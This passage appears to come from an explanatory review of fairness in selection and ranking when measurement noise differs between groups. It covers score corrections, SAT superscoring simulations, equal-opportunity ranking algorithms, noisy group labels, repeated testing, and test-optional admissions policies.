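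A score adjustment that treats the groups differently can change how many people the selector takes from each. Leshchikova and colleagues compare selection by raw scores and by Kelley's formula with selection without errors. When the selector takes only a small share of people, raw scores select too many from the noisier group and Kelley's formula selects too few, as in the college example. They conclude that only group-specific cutoffs can restore the numbers that error-free selection would take from each group, but standardizing scores within each group also restores them, because it is equivalent to using group-specific cutoffs.

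No adjustment of this kind can select the same people as error-free scores would, because it leaves the order within each group unchanged. When the college takes 100 applicants from each group, those from the noisily measured group have an average true quality of 1.24. With perfect scores, the 100 chosen from that group would have averaged 1.75.

Selection can also harm people, and when noise in a group's scores gets more of its members selected, the extra places are more likely to go to those whom selection harms. Leshchikova and colleagues simulated this using a survey of 2,499 dating-platform users, in which women were on average less willing than men to hear from another person's AI agent. They doubled the noise in the estimates for women but not for men. The rate at which the platform contacted women rose from 62 to 90 percent of the rate for men. This made contact rates more equal,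 but the women chosen were less willing on average, and unwanted contacts per woman rose from 0.73 to 1.61 times the figure for men.

The doubled noise was hypothetical. In the survey, the estimates were almost equally precise for women and men, and about 7.5 percent noisier for people who answered in English than for those who answered in Russian. The survey records what people said they would welcome, not how they reacted to a real message.

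### A simulation of SAT retakes

Among these studies, the largest reported gain from a group-specific correction comes from a simulation of college admissions. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, by Ling, Sen and Ziani, models students who decide how hard to study for the SAT and whether to retake it. Each student's math and verbal abilities determine how much the student learns from an hour of study, and each additional hour adds less. The score in each subject is what the student has learned plus test-day luck, which varies equally for rich and poor students.

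Wealth makes both studying and retaking cheaper. After seeing the first score, the student takes the test a second time if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost. The college wants the students with the most ability, and has to decide how to combine the results of two attempts. Two existing rules are common:

- **Single-sitting** uses the attempt with the better total.
- **Superscoring** uses the best result in each subject, even if they come from different days.

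A student who gets 700 in math and 600 in verbal on the first attempt, then 640 and 680 on the second, has a best single-sitting score of 1320 and a superscore of 1380.

Superscoring and single-sitting both favour a student's luckier results, and superscoring does so more thoroughly because it takes the best result in each subject. With two attempts and normally distributed luck, the better result in a subject overstates what the student knows by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of luck. Students who can't afford a second attempt get no such boost. But superscoring does help poorer students in one way, by letting them prepare for one subject at a time. The model implies that some able students would take the test under superscoring but not under single-sitting, because preparing for every subject at once is too much for them.

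The paper proposes three corrections to superscoring:

- The **variance tax** requires students to submit both attempts and takes a weighted average of the better and the worse, with more weight on the better. With weights of 75 and 25 percent, the expected boost from luck falls by half.
- The **full-information correction** subtracts the boost that a student would expect from luck, given the number of attempts.
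- The **contextual correction** is the method described earlier, which equalizes true positive rates with a different deduction for each wealth group.

Only the contextual correction uses group membership.

Ling, Sen and Ziani simulated 10,000 students, using the College Board's 2025 figures for SAT scores and family income. The college admits 500, and the 500 students with the most ability count as qualified. The table shows what share of the qualified students in the poorest and richest fifths the college rejects. It also gives the total number of qualified students rejected, calculated from the rates for all five groups.

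| Scoring rule | Qualified rejected, poorest fifth | Qualified rejected, richest fifth | Qualified rejected, all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sitting | 76% | 8.2% | 73 |
| Superscoring | 76% | 8.6% | 76 |
| Variance tax | 64% | 5.6% | 58 |
| Full-information correction | 52% | 9.5% | 70 |
| Contextual correction | 16% | 15.1% | 69 |

The contextual correction reduces the poorest group's false negative rate from 76 to 16 percent, while corrections that ignore group membership reduce it to 52 percent at best. The richest group's rate rises from 8.6 to 15.1 percent, but the college still rejects fewer qualified students overall than under superscoring. It gives up nothing by that measure here because superscoring was far from the best possible rule.

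The variance tax identifies more of the qualified students than any other rule, probably because it uses each student's worse attempt, which the other rules ignore. It can therefore change the order of students within a wealth group, which no bonus or quota can do. But it helps the poorest students much less, because it does not address their higher cost of studying.

The fall from 76 to 16 percent is based on very few students. To match the College Board data, the simulation has 1,256 students in the poorest fifth, and only 25 of them are qualified, so the number of qualified students rejected fell from 19 to 4. When the researchers varied the amount of luck and how much students care about the future, the poorest group's rate averaged 68 percent under superscoring and 25 percent with the contextual correction. The ranking of the corrections stayed the same, but the gain was smaller. The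 simulation also sets the deductions using exact knowledge of who is qualified, which a real college doesn't have.

The 52 percent figure is also uncertain because, according to the appendix, the researchers applied the full-information correction to scores from students who were still responding to superscoring. The main text says the correction discourages students from retaking the test just to get lucky, so its real effect could be larger or smaller. The same uncertainty about how students respond to scoring rules applies to other models.

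Superscoring also biases scores in favor of richer students in this model. Test-day luck varies equally for everyone, but 95 percent of the richest students retake the test under superscoring, compared with 47 percent of the poorest. Because retakers keep their better result, luck raises rich students' scores more on average. Subtracting points can remove this bias, which helps explain why a group-specific deduction works well here. It would help a college less if one group's scores were noisier but not biased.

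Much of the gap between rich and poor students depends on the model's definition of quality. The college in the simulation wants students who gain the most from each hour of study, so it treats a score as misleading if it reflects many hours of preparation that the student could afford. A college that cares about how much students know when they arrive would treat part of that score as real quality, and would count fewer rejections of poor students as mistakes.

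## How can a whole ranking give qualified candidates equal chances?

A pair of cutoffs gives equal opportunity for one particular number of places, but many selectors don't fix that number in advance. They sort the candidates with a statistical model, read from the top, and stop when they have found enough good people or run out of time. A fair list therefore has to give qualified members of both groups the same chance of being selected at every possible stopping point. A fixed bonus can't do this, because the right bonus changes with the number of places.

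### An equal share at every depth

Rastogi and Joachims designed a ranking for human reviewers who read down a list and decide on each candidate. The model only sets the reading order. In their example of 12,000 applicants for 500 places, ranking applicants by their probability of being qualified excludes everyone from the group with less accurate scores.

If the predictions are calibrated, adding up a group's probabilities gives its expected number of qualified members, even though the predictions don't show which members are qualified. For the noisily measured group, this is 2,000 × 0.1 = 200. For the precisely measured group, it is 1,000 × 0.9 + 9,000 × 0.01 = 990.

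Equal-opportunity ranking requires the following share to be the same for both groups at every depth k:

share found = expected qualified members in the top k ÷ expected qualified members in the whole group

This is the true positive rate, calculated from expected numbers. Rastogi and Joachims base the standard on a lottery, because a random reading order would on average reach the same share of each group's qualified candidates. They aim to keep that property while finding qualified people much faster.

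In the admissions example, an applicant with a 90 percent chance adds 1/1,100 to the precisely measured group's share, and an applicant with a 10 percent chance adds 1/2,000 to the noisily measured group's share. A fair list therefore has 20 applicants from the noisily measured group for every 11 from the precisely measured group. The table shows how far the staff would have to read to find 500 qualified people.

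| Reading order | Applications read | Share of qualified found, precisely and noisily measured |
|---|---|---|
| By probability | 556 | 51% and 0% |
| Demographic parity | 652 | 49% and 5% |
| Equal opportunity | 1,303 | 42% and 42% |
| Random | 5,042 | 42% and 42% |

The reviewers turn down everyone who isn't qualified, so the college ends up with 500 qualified students whichever order it uses. The fair order more than doubles the reading time but doesn't lower the quality of the class.

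### Building the list

The algorithm sorts each group by probability. At each position it compares the best remaining candidate from each group and picks the one who leaves the smaller gap between the two groups' shares.

Rastogi and Joachims illustrate it with 25 patients who might be eligible for a medical trial. The precisely measured group has 17 patients, whose highest chances of being eligible are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The noisily measured group has eight, whose highest chances are 0.6 and 0.6. Under the model, the expected number of eligible patients is four in each group, so a patient with a chance of 0.9 adds 0.9 ÷ 4, or 22.5 percentage points, to the group's share.

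| Position | Gap if the next patient is from the precisely measured group | Gap if from the noisily measured group | Group chosen | Shares found so far, precisely and noisily measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 points | 15 points | Noisily measured | 0% and 15% |
| 2 | 7.5 points | 30 points | Precisely measured | 22.5% and 15% |
| 3 | 30 points | 7.5 points | Noisily measured | 22.5% and 30% |
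| 4 | 15 points | about 20 points | Precisely measured | 45% and 30% |

The gap can't be zero at every position, because each patient changes only one group's share. In this example, the gap never exceeds 15 points.

Sorting n candidates takes time proportional to n log n, and merging the two sorted lists takes time proportional to n, so the method is practical for very long lists. With more than two groups, the algorithm minimizes the gap between the group furthest ahead and the group furthest behind.

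### What the algorithm guarantees

Rastogi and Joachims proved that the gap never exceeds half the sum of the two groups' largest steps, which are the steps for their top candidates:

largest possible gap = ½ × (largest step in one group + largest step in the other)

That is 19 points for the 25 patients, but only 0.07 points for the 12,000 applicants, since one person hardly changes the share of a large group. The proof works position by position. If one group is ahead and its next candidate would push the gap over the limit, the algorithm can take a candidate from the other group instead, which moves the gap the opposite way. This can't overshoot the limit on the other side, because the two steps together are never more than twice the limit.

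A second theorem shows that, at any depth, the algorithm's list includes nearly as many qualified candidates as the best possible selection of the same size with an equally small gap. The shortfall is at most 0.24 expected eligible patients for the top four patients, and less than one qualified person at any depth for the college applicants. Where the gap is exactly zero, no equally fair selection of the same size includes more qualified candidates.

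To prove this, Rastogi and Joachims imagine that the selector could take fractions of candidates. This can't make the best possible result worse, and it turns the problem into a linear program, which has a standard method for calculating an upper limit on the best result. They calculate one from the probabilities of the last candidates taken from each group, and show that the algorithm's result is close to it.

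The theorem compares the list only with other fair lists, so it doesn't limit how much efficiency is lost by requiring fairness. In the admissions example, the algorithm is almost perfectly efficient by this standard, yet the staff read more than twice as many applications as they would if they read them in order of probability.

### Other rules for fair rankings

Most fair-ranking methods aim at something other than equal shares of the qualified. Rastogi and Joachims applied several to the 25 patients and measured the gap in the top four:

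| Rule | Gap between the groups' shares |
|---|---|
| By probability | 83 points |
| Equal exposure | 58 points |
| Demographic parity | 50 points |
| Minimum share for the noisily measured group | 50 points |
| Random sampling from the predictions | 29 points |
| Equal opportunity | 15 points |

The fairest list finds slightly fewer eligible patients, an expected 3.0 compared with 3.2 under parity and 3.3 in order of probability.

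Parity does badly here partly because it is based only on group size, and the groups have different shares of eligible patients. About half of the noisily measured patients are eligible, compared with a quarter of the others. Even if the model made no errors, parity would leave a gap between the groups in eligible patients' chances of being selected.

Minimum-share rules require every top section of the list to include some members of a protected group. The best-known one, FA\*IR, sets the minimum low enough that a fair random process would rarely fall below it. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) adapts the method to a finite pool of candidates. Even when two groups are equally good, such rules can leave a wide gap between their qualified candidates' chances of selection. In another example from Rastogi and Joachims, each group has six candidates, three of whom are expected to be qualified. In the precisely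 measured group, four candidates have a 70 percent chance of being qualified and two have a 10 percent chance, while everyone in the noisily measured group has a 50 percent chance. FA\*IR requires only one member of the noisily measured group in the top four, which leaves a gap of 53 percentage points. Equal-opportunity ranking includes two and leaves a gap of 13. The selector must also decide which group FA\*IR protects, and if they choose the precisely measured group, all four places go to that group.

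*hyperFA\*IR* leaves out equal opportunity because testing it requires knowing who is really qualified. Rastogi and Joachims avoid this problem by adding up candidates' calibrated probabilities of being qualified, so their method works only as well as those probabilities are calibrated.

Exposure-based rules divide readers' total attention between groups in proportion to their expected numbers of qualified members, counting higher positions for more because readers pay more attention to the top of a list. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), exposure is a better unit of fairness than selection for hiring, because recruiters look hardest at the top candidates whether or not they hire them. A common formula gives position k a weight of 1 ÷ log₂(1 + k), so the second position gets 63 percent of the attention of the first, and the third gets half.

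The rule counts attention given to unqualified candidates toward a group's total, so it can leave qualified candidates with unequal chances when scores are less accurate for one group. If the groups are equally large, the rule can put the near-certain successes from the precisely measured group first, the noisily measured group in the middle, and the near-certain failures from the precisely measured group last. Both groups get the same total attention, but a reader who stops early sees few people from the noisily measured group. Among the 25 patients, the rule instead unfairly favors the noisily measured group. That group is smaller but must get the same total attention, so it gets most of the top four places.

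A different formula would bring the exposure measure close to equal opportunity. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) weights the attention each candidate gets by the candidate's relevance, and notes that one could divide a group's total by its total relevance instead of its size. If attention were equal across the top k positions and zero below, that version would be the same as the equal-opportunity gap at depth k.

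Another approach is to compare pairs of individuals from different groups and check how the list orders them. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) lists pairwise comparison, proportional representation and exposure as the main ways to define fairness in a ranking.

### Sampling from the predictions

Randomizing a ranking can also compensate for uncertainty about candidates' merit. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, start with two applicants whose grade averages are 3.9 and 3.8. The first is only slightly more likely to be the better one, so they consider it unfair to always rank that applicant first. Under their rule, a candidate who has a 30 percent chance of truly belonging in the top k should appear in the top k at least 30 percent of the time.

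A simple way to do this is to draw a plausible true quality for each candidate from the model's predictions, rank everyone by the drawn values, and draw again for the next list. If this lowers the quality of the selection too much, selectors can require a weaker version, in which each candidate gets at least a set fraction of the chance that full fairness would give. Singh and colleagues calculate the best such ranking with a linear program, which is feasible for several hundred candidates. In one example, a selector has two places and three candidates, one who is certain to be good and two who each have a 50 percent chance of being good. The selector can give everyone at least six-sevenths of their fair chance without lowering the expected quality of the selection, by always choosing the certain candidate but not always ranking that person first.

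Sampling treats individuals fairly in this sense, but it ignores groups and doesn't produce equal opportunity. At the college, the drawn values have the same distribution in both groups because true quality does, so the college would admit about 100 people from each, as under demographic parity. But it would no longer take the highest scorers in each group. It would admit 69 percent of the qualified applicants in the precisely measured group and 32 percent in the noisily measured group, compared with 78 and 47 percent under parity. The average quality of the class would be about 17 percent lower than under the expected-quality rule, twice the loss from equal opportunity.

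Singh and colleagues found much smaller losses when they ranked films by their average ratings. For lists of 40 films, full fairness lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 percent under the most extreme conditions they tried. The measure makes losses look small because every film has a rating between 1 and 5, so even a random order scores well above zero. They also built a paper recommender for a 2020 computer science conference and gave half of its users fairer rankings. They conclude from the two experiments that a high level of fairness can be achieved with little loss in settings like these.

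A film site shows thousands of lists, so its random draws even out. A college or employer usually makes one list, and someone who loses the draw gets no second chance. It is also hard to verify that a single decision was random. Equal-opportunity ranking is not random, and its limit on the gap between groups holds for every list, so it suits a single high-stakes decision better.

A ranking made without randomness can change abruptly when the predictions barely change. If two candidates from the same group have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.500, a tiny revision to the model can swap them. *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* studies rankings, including random ones, that are stable under such revisions and fair to both individuals and subgroups.

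### Tests on simulated and real data

Rastogi and Joachims compared the rules on two simulated groups of about 30 candidates, each with about 15 expected to be qualified. In the precisely measured group, nearly all candidates had a probability of being qualified close to 0 or 1. In the noisily measured group, most probabilities were between 0.3 and 0.7 under high disparity, but under low disparity they were as close to 0 or 1 as the other group's.

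Unfairness is the gap between the groups' shares, added up over every position. Effectiveness is the improvement over a random order in the share of qualified candidates found, also added up over every position. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

| Rule | Unfairness, high disparity | Effectiveness, high disparity | Unfairness, low disparity | Effectiveness, low disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
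| Equal opportunity | 1.07 | 10.44 | 1.02 | 14.58 |
| By probability | 15.41 | 12.11 | 2.63 | 14.62 |
| Demographic parity | 11.09 | 10.07 | 2.42 | 14.49 |
| Minimum share (FA\*IR) | 13.33 | 11.98 | 2.95 | 14.62 |
| Equal exposure | 9.23 | 11.59 | 3.26 | 14.62 |
| Random sampling from the predictions | 11.77 | 7.66 | 4.49 | 12.81 |
| Random order | 5.96 | 0 | 6.49 | 0 |

Under high disparity, equal-opportunity ranking has an average gap of less than 2 points per position, compared with about 25 points for ranking by probability. It loses 14 percent of the benefit that ranking by probability has over a random order, but almost none of it under low disparity. Even the random order is less fair than equal-opportunity ranking, because any single random list favors one group by luck.

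The effectiveness figures count every position equally, even those near the bottom that few reviewers reach. This helps explain why equal opportunity appears to lose slightly less than parity here, although it loses four times as much at the college. In the lower half of the list, parity keeps adding people from the precisely measured group who are almost certainly unqualified, while equal opportunity adds people from the other group who may well be qualified. A selector who reads only the top quarter would lose more from equal opportunity than the table indicates. In the first 15 positions, ranking by probability would find 14 or 15 qualified candidates, and equal-opportunity ranking would find about 12.

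The simulated probabilities were correct by construction, so Rastogi and Joachims also tested the method with learned ones. They trained a model on 2018 American census survey data to predict who earned more than $50,000, which stood in for being qualified. They calibrated the model separately for each racial group and used it to rank people who were not in the training data. In Alabama, which had 22,268 records, equal-opportunity ranking kept the gap between Black and White people close to zero when checked against actual incomes, while ranking by probability, by parity or by sampling did not. A test with four racial groups in New York gave similar results. In both states, the method missed only slightly more high earners than ranking by probability.

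This is good evidence that the method can work with estimated probabilities. But the training and test data came from the same survey and year, so the calibration carried over easily. It may not carry over when a college uses last year's data to rank this year's applicants.

Rastogi and Joachims also tried the method as an audit tool, on 1,485 Amazon searches that The Markup, a news organization, had recorded. The two groups were products from Amazon's own brands and those from other brands. At some depths the gap was further from zero in Amazon's rankings than in an equal-opportunity ranking, which may mean that Amazon favored its own brands. The researchers don't treat this as conclusive, because their model judged relevance from product titles alone, while Amazon may also use descriptions and star ratings. To settle the question, an auditor would need access to Amazon's own model.

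### When predictions or reviewers are wrong

The method assumes that predictions are calibrated within each group, but some errors are harmless. If the model halves every probability in one group, the list doesn't change, because each person's share of the group's total stays the same. Errors that exaggerate differences within a group are more serious. Suppose each of a group's eight members has a 50 percent chance of being qualified, but the model gives four of them 90 percent and four 10 percent. The expected total of four qualified members is correct. After ranking two people from this group, the algorithm estimates that it has found 45 percent of the group's qualified members, when the true figure is 25 percent, so it will rank the rest of the group too low.

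The method also assumes that reviewers recognize every qualified candidate and reject every unqualified one. Suppose instead that the reviewers in the admissions example accept 80 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones, whatever their group. If they read applications in order of probability, about seven of the 500 admitted students would be unqualified. With equal-opportunity ranking, about 84 would be, including more than half of those admitted from the group with noisier scores. Equal-opportunity ranking again produces a weaker class, because reviewers read more applications from people who are unlikely to be qualified and so have more chances to admit someone unqualified.

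Reviewers may also become less accurate as they read. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that suggests a reading order for job applications at a Dutch platform for academic vacancies and leaves every decision to the hiring committee. In a test with 300 artificial CVs, a committee following the tool's order would find 95 percent of the relevant candidates after reading 49 percent of the pile. In an arbitrary order, it would need to read 95 percent of the pile to find as many. They note that strong candidates at the bottom are read "by tired eyes." If fatigue makes reviewers less accurate, position affects a candidate's chances even when the committee reads everything.

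Rastogi and Joachims expect that moving uncertain candidates up the list will also lead to a better model, because reviewers' decisions about them become training data. The CV tool provides some evidence against relying on this. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated asking the committee to label the most uncertain CVs first. The model became slightly worse than with randomly chosen CVs, and the committee had to read 82 percent of the pile instead of 69 percent to find 95 percent of the relevant candidates. This result may not carry over, because those CVs were uncertain as individuals and did not belong to a group that the model measured badly.

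### When group membership is uncertain

Equal-opportunity ranking requires knowing which group each candidate belongs to, and Rastogi and Joachims allow each person to belong to only one group. Employers and search engine operators often lack this information or guess it from names, addresses or photographs.

A fairness rule can do harm when it relies on wrong guesses about candidates' groups, as *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2021) shows for selection without ranking. Suppose half of 1,000 equally good candidates are non-White, and software wrongly labels a fifth of the non-White candidates as White but labels every White candidate correctly. Choosing the best 100 would give about 50 places to each group. A rule that reserves 50 places for each label would create a disparity by giving about 58 places to non-White candidates, because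 some of the candidates labeled White are non-White.

The chance that a label is wrong can also depend on a candidate's score. If one group scores much higher than the other, a high scorer labeled as belonging to the lower-scoring group is especially likely to be mislabeled. Mehrotra and Celis therefore estimate each person's group from both the score and the label, and apply the fairness rule to the expected number of people selected from each group. Their guarantee is useful only for large selections. For the college's 200 places, one version allows an error of 82 places and holds with at least 44 percent probability.

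Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, extend this approach to rankings. Their method finds the best list in which the expected number of people from each group stays within a limit at every depth. The limit has to be looser near the top. If everyone has a 50 percent chance of belonging to either group, the first two people will be from the same group half the time, whatever the algorithm does. For equal representation, the limit at depth k is roughly

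k ÷ 2 × (1 + 1 ÷ √k)

This allows about 55 people from one group in the top 100, or three in the top four. Mehrotra and Vishnoi proved that no method can do much better. In their experiments, their method's fairest lists scored 2 to 10 percent higher on a standard measure of fairness than the fairest lists from earlier methods.

These limits apply to the total number of group members who appear, qualified or not, so they don't provide equal opportunity. A selector could estimate a group's expected number of qualified members by multiplying each candidate's chance of being qualified by their chance of belonging to the group, then adding the results. This works only if being qualified and belonging to the group are unrelated among candidates about whom the model has the same information. The example of the mislabeled high scorers shows how this can fail.

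Some work uses uncertainty about quality instead of about groups. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) adjusts the ranking within the model's uncertainty about each score, to correct for past bias with less loss of quality.

Auditors have an easier task, because they need only group totals to measure a ranking's fairness. Counting a classifier's predicted labels gives biased totals, but an auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct them. If a classifier recognizes 80 percent of a group's members, wrongly includes 10 percent of everyone else, and labels 31 percent of a list as members, the true share is 30 percent. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris, 2025) presents an estimator that works with group totals in this way and handles several groups at once. It was more accurate than earlier methods. The estimator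 compares the mix of groups in a ranking with a target mix, so an auditor testing for equal opportunity would also need to know how many members of each group are qualified.

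## Would better measurement remove the conflict?

More accurate scores for the noisily measured group would reduce the conflict at its source, whereas cutoffs, quotas and fair rankings all use what the selector already knows about each candidate. If the college's scores had a reliability of 0.9 in both groups, the expected-quality rule, demographic parity and equal opportunity would all admit 100 people from each group.

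The simplest way to equalize accuracy is to test the noisily measured group more often. If the errors in different tests are unrelated, averaging n tests divides the variance of the noise by n. Cohen and colleagues prove that a selector can therefore do this by giving each group tests in proportion to its noise variance. At the college the variances are 1 and 0.11, so applicants from the noisily measured group need nine tests for every one that the others take. The table shows the results under the expected-quality rule, with the precisely measured group first in each pair.

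| Tests per applicant, noisily measured group | Reliability, noisily measured group | Places | True positive rates | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 133 and 67 | 88% and 37% | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 117 and 83 | 84% and 52% | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 107 and 93 | 80% and 65% | 1.62 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 100 and 100 | 78% and 78% | 1.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the early tests. The second test raises average quality by about 0.08, while the last five together raise it by less than 0.05. Better measurement lowers the chance of admission for qualified members of the precisely measured group, because the college overlooks fewer of their competitors. But the college finds 156 qualified applicants instead of 125, which no change of cutoffs could achieve.

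Equal accuracy alone is not enough, because the college could also achieve it by throwing away information about the precisely measured group until the reliability of that group's scores fell to 0.5. It would still admit 100 people from each group, but it would find only 47 percent of the qualified applicants, and average quality would drop to 1.24.

Extra tests also help only to the extent that their errors differ. If the same readers misjudge the same unfamiliar high school every time, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the error. If all the tests shared half of the noise variance, no number of tests could raise reliability above 0.67.

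### Testing until the employer is sure

Giving everyone nine tests is wasteful when some candidates are clearly strong or weak after two. Cohen and colleagues also apply their model of pass-or-fail tests to an employer who decides after each test whether to hire, reject or test again, and who never runs out of new candidates. The employer hires a candidate once the chance that they are skilled is high enough. The employer rejects them once that chance falls below the share of skilled people in the pool, because a new candidate would then be more likely to be skilled.

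Suppose half of all candidates are skilled and the employer wants to be 95 percent sure a candidate is skilled before hiring. Tests are wrong 10 percent of the time in the precisely measured group and 30 percent of the time in the other. Anyone who fails the first test is rejected, which eliminates skilled people in the noisily measured group at three times the rate. Those who remain in that group need four more passes than failures to be hired, compared with two in the precisely measured group, because each pass is weaker evidence of skill.

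| Group | Employer rejects when failures exceed passes by | Skilled candidates rejected | Unskilled candidates hired | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precisely measured | 1 | 11% | 1.1% | 1.6 |
| Noisily measured | 1 | 42% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Noisily measured | 2 | 18% | 2.8% | 6.0 |
| Noisily measured | 3 | 8% | 3.1% | 7.8 |

The employer can equalize false negative rates by allowing more failures in the noisily measured group. Cohen and colleagues suggest multiplying the rejection threshold by the ratio of the two error rates. Here that lowers the threshold from a 50 percent chance of being skilled to about 17 percent, which gives the rule in the third row. The false negative rates match only approximately, because a candidate can only be behind by a whole number of failures. To reach a false negative rate of exactly 11 percent, the employer would have to choose randomly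 between the last two rules.

Even under the third row's rule, a skilled candidate from the noisily measured group takes more than seven tests on average, compared with two for a skilled candidate from the other group. The employer also hires slightly more unskilled people from the noisily measured group. Cohen and colleagues conclude that when noise differs, an employer can't give both groups the same hiring standard, expected number of tests and false negative rate all at once. If each test is an interview that takes a day off work, skilled candidates from the noisily measured group bear part of the burden of equal opportunity by missing more work.

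### Paying for information that could change a decision

Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, consider a lender that pays for both loans and background checks from one budget. In their example, the lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400 and a check costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected benefit of $750. The other eight have no credit history. Loans to half of them would produce a benefit of $1,000 and loans to the other half would produce nothing, so before a check, a loan to any of the eight has an expected benefit of $500.

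Without checks, the lender makes five loans to the people with credit histories, for a total benefit of $3,750. If it checks the other eight people, it spends $400 and can afford only four loans, but it expects to find four people whose loans would each bring a benefit of $1,000. The total rises to $4,000, and every loan goes to the group that previously got none.

A check is worth paying for only if it could move someone across the cutoff. The algorithm therefore tries many cutoffs. For each one, it calculates every applicant's chance of crossing, chooses whom to check within the budget, and records the total benefit. The same logic could save the college most of its testing costs. If an applicant in the noisily measured group has an expected quality of 0.3 after one test, they have only a 2 percent chance of getting in after a second test. If the college retested only the 336 applicants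 above that level, it would pay for a third of the tests and miss about two of the 83 people it would otherwise admit.

Cai and colleagues also tried the method on a German data set of 1,000 people. The data set has full information on everyone, but they hid it for people who don't own their homes and set the price of revealing it at $100. They required loans to this group to produce at least $50,000 of benefit. The best policy without checks produced $102,000 in total, and the best policy with checks produced $119,000, or 17 percent more. The gain depends on the price they set and on how much a real check would reveal.

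### When an application has several parts

A college usually has grades, letters and test scores together, and each may be noisier for one group than for another. Garg and colleagues extend the standard model to this case. They measure the precision of each part of the application by 1 ÷ the variance of its noise in the applicant's group. After subtracting any known bias from each part, the best estimate is a weighted average:

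expected true quality = (w × overall average + sum of (precision × corrected score)) ÷ (w + sum of precisions)

Here w is 1 divided by the variance of true quality. With one score, this is Kelley's formula. With several scores whose precisions add up to S, the reliability of the whole application is S ÷ (w + S). As with a single score, the less precisely measured group gets less than its share of places at a selective college, and its shortfall grows as the gap in total precision widens.

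A test that is equally accurate for both groups can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for the other. Suppose the college's scores combine a transcript with an admissions test whose noise variance is 2 in both groups (a precision of 0.5). The transcript has a precision of 8.5 in the precisely measured group and 0.5 in the other. Together, the transcript and test give the familiar reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Without the test, reliability falls only to 0.89 in the first group but to 0.33 in the second.

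If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the quality of admitted applicants in both groups. It raises the less accurately measured group's share of places only if the two groups' reliabilities become proportionally closer, as they would if the test were the main source of the gap in reliability. Even then, dropping the test lowers very strong applicants' chances of admission in both groups and widens the difference in chances between equally strong applicants from the two groups.

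The answer can change if some people can't take the test. Garg and colleagues cite research finding that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would score that well but never take the test. A college that requires the test loses these applicants. The next table assumes that everyone in the precisely measured group can take the test, and that access to the test in the other group is unrelated to quality.

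| Policy | Share of the noisily measured group who can take the test | Places | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test required | 100% | 133 and 67 | 1.48 |
| Test required | 50% | 156 and 44 | 1.42 |
| Test required | 30% | 170 and 30 | 1.39 |
| No test | any | 153 and 47 | 1.40 |

Dropping the test gives the less accurately measured group more places if fewer than about 55 percent of its members can take it, but raises the quality of the class only if fewer than about 40 percent can. Between 40 and 55 percent, the college has to choose between giving the group more places and admitting a better class. Garg and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general, but where they fall depends on everything else in the application.

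### Simulations with Texas data

Garg and colleagues used records of students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997 to see whether realistic numbers fall on both sides of the thresholds. They treated grades after the first year as true quality and divided students by whether their high schools served richer or poorer families. The noise in class rank had a standard deviation of 2.00 for students from the richer schools and 2.65 for those from the poorer schools. For test scores, it was 3.30 for the richer schools and 3.11 for the poorer ones.

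They then simulated 10,000 applicants for 1,000 places, half from each group. Everyone from the richer schools could take the test, but only 40 percent of the others did. In one version, those 40 percent were a random sample. In the other, students knew the rest of their application and paid for the test only if their chances seemed good enough. In each pair of figures, the first is the result with the test.

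| Other information | Who takes the test in the poorer group | Average later grades | Poorer group's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Those with good chances | 3.42 and 3.33 | 40.8% and 35.7% |
| Class rank | A random 40% | 3.38 and 3.33 | 23.7% and 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | Those with good chances | 3.76 and 3.74 | 52.5% and 52.4% |
| First-year college grades | A random 40% | 3.66 and 3.74 | 29.4% and 52.4% |

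Dropping the test harms both aims in the first row and improves both in the last. First-year grades are so informative that the test adds little, so losing 60 percent of a group's applicants by requiring it does far more harm than doing without the scores. Requiring the test does much less damage when most of the students who skip it would have been rejected anyway.

The simulation shows what could happen, and Garg and colleagues warn against reading it as advice to any particular college. Over 99.9 percent of applicants in the data had test scores, so the researchers had to simulate the barrier to testing. They based the 40 percent on California figures, in which students from the poorest two-fifths of families were 38 percent as likely to take the SAT as those from the richest two-fifths.

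The right policy can also depend on what other colleges do. In another simulation, with an expensive test and two colleges, the more popular college admitted a better class when it matched its rival's choice to require or drop the test. Many students would pay for a test that both colleges required but not for one that only the more popular college required.

### What affirmative action can't repair

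Garg and colleagues model affirmative action as a fixed share of places for the noisily measured group, up to its share of the population. This narrows the gap in admission chances between equally good applicants from the two groups at every level of quality, but doesn't close it for the strongest. For applicants with a true quality of 2, giving the groups equal numbers of places would lower the precisely measured group's chance of admission from 99 to 97 percent and raise the noisily measured group's from 45 to 57 percent. Giving each applicant in the noisily measured group nine tests would make both chances 97 percent. Reserved places also widen the difference in average quality between the admitted members of the two groups, because the college goes further down the noisily measured group's list and less far down the other.

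### Colleges that dropped their tests

The pandemic was closer to a real trial. In the 2021–22 season, 95 percent of the colleges using the Common Application, a shared form for applying to many American colleges, did not require test scores. Most were test-optional, meaning applicants could choose whether to submit a score. City Journal's *Which Colleges Need Standardized Tests the Most?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 all eight Ivy League universities had decided to bring the requirement back.

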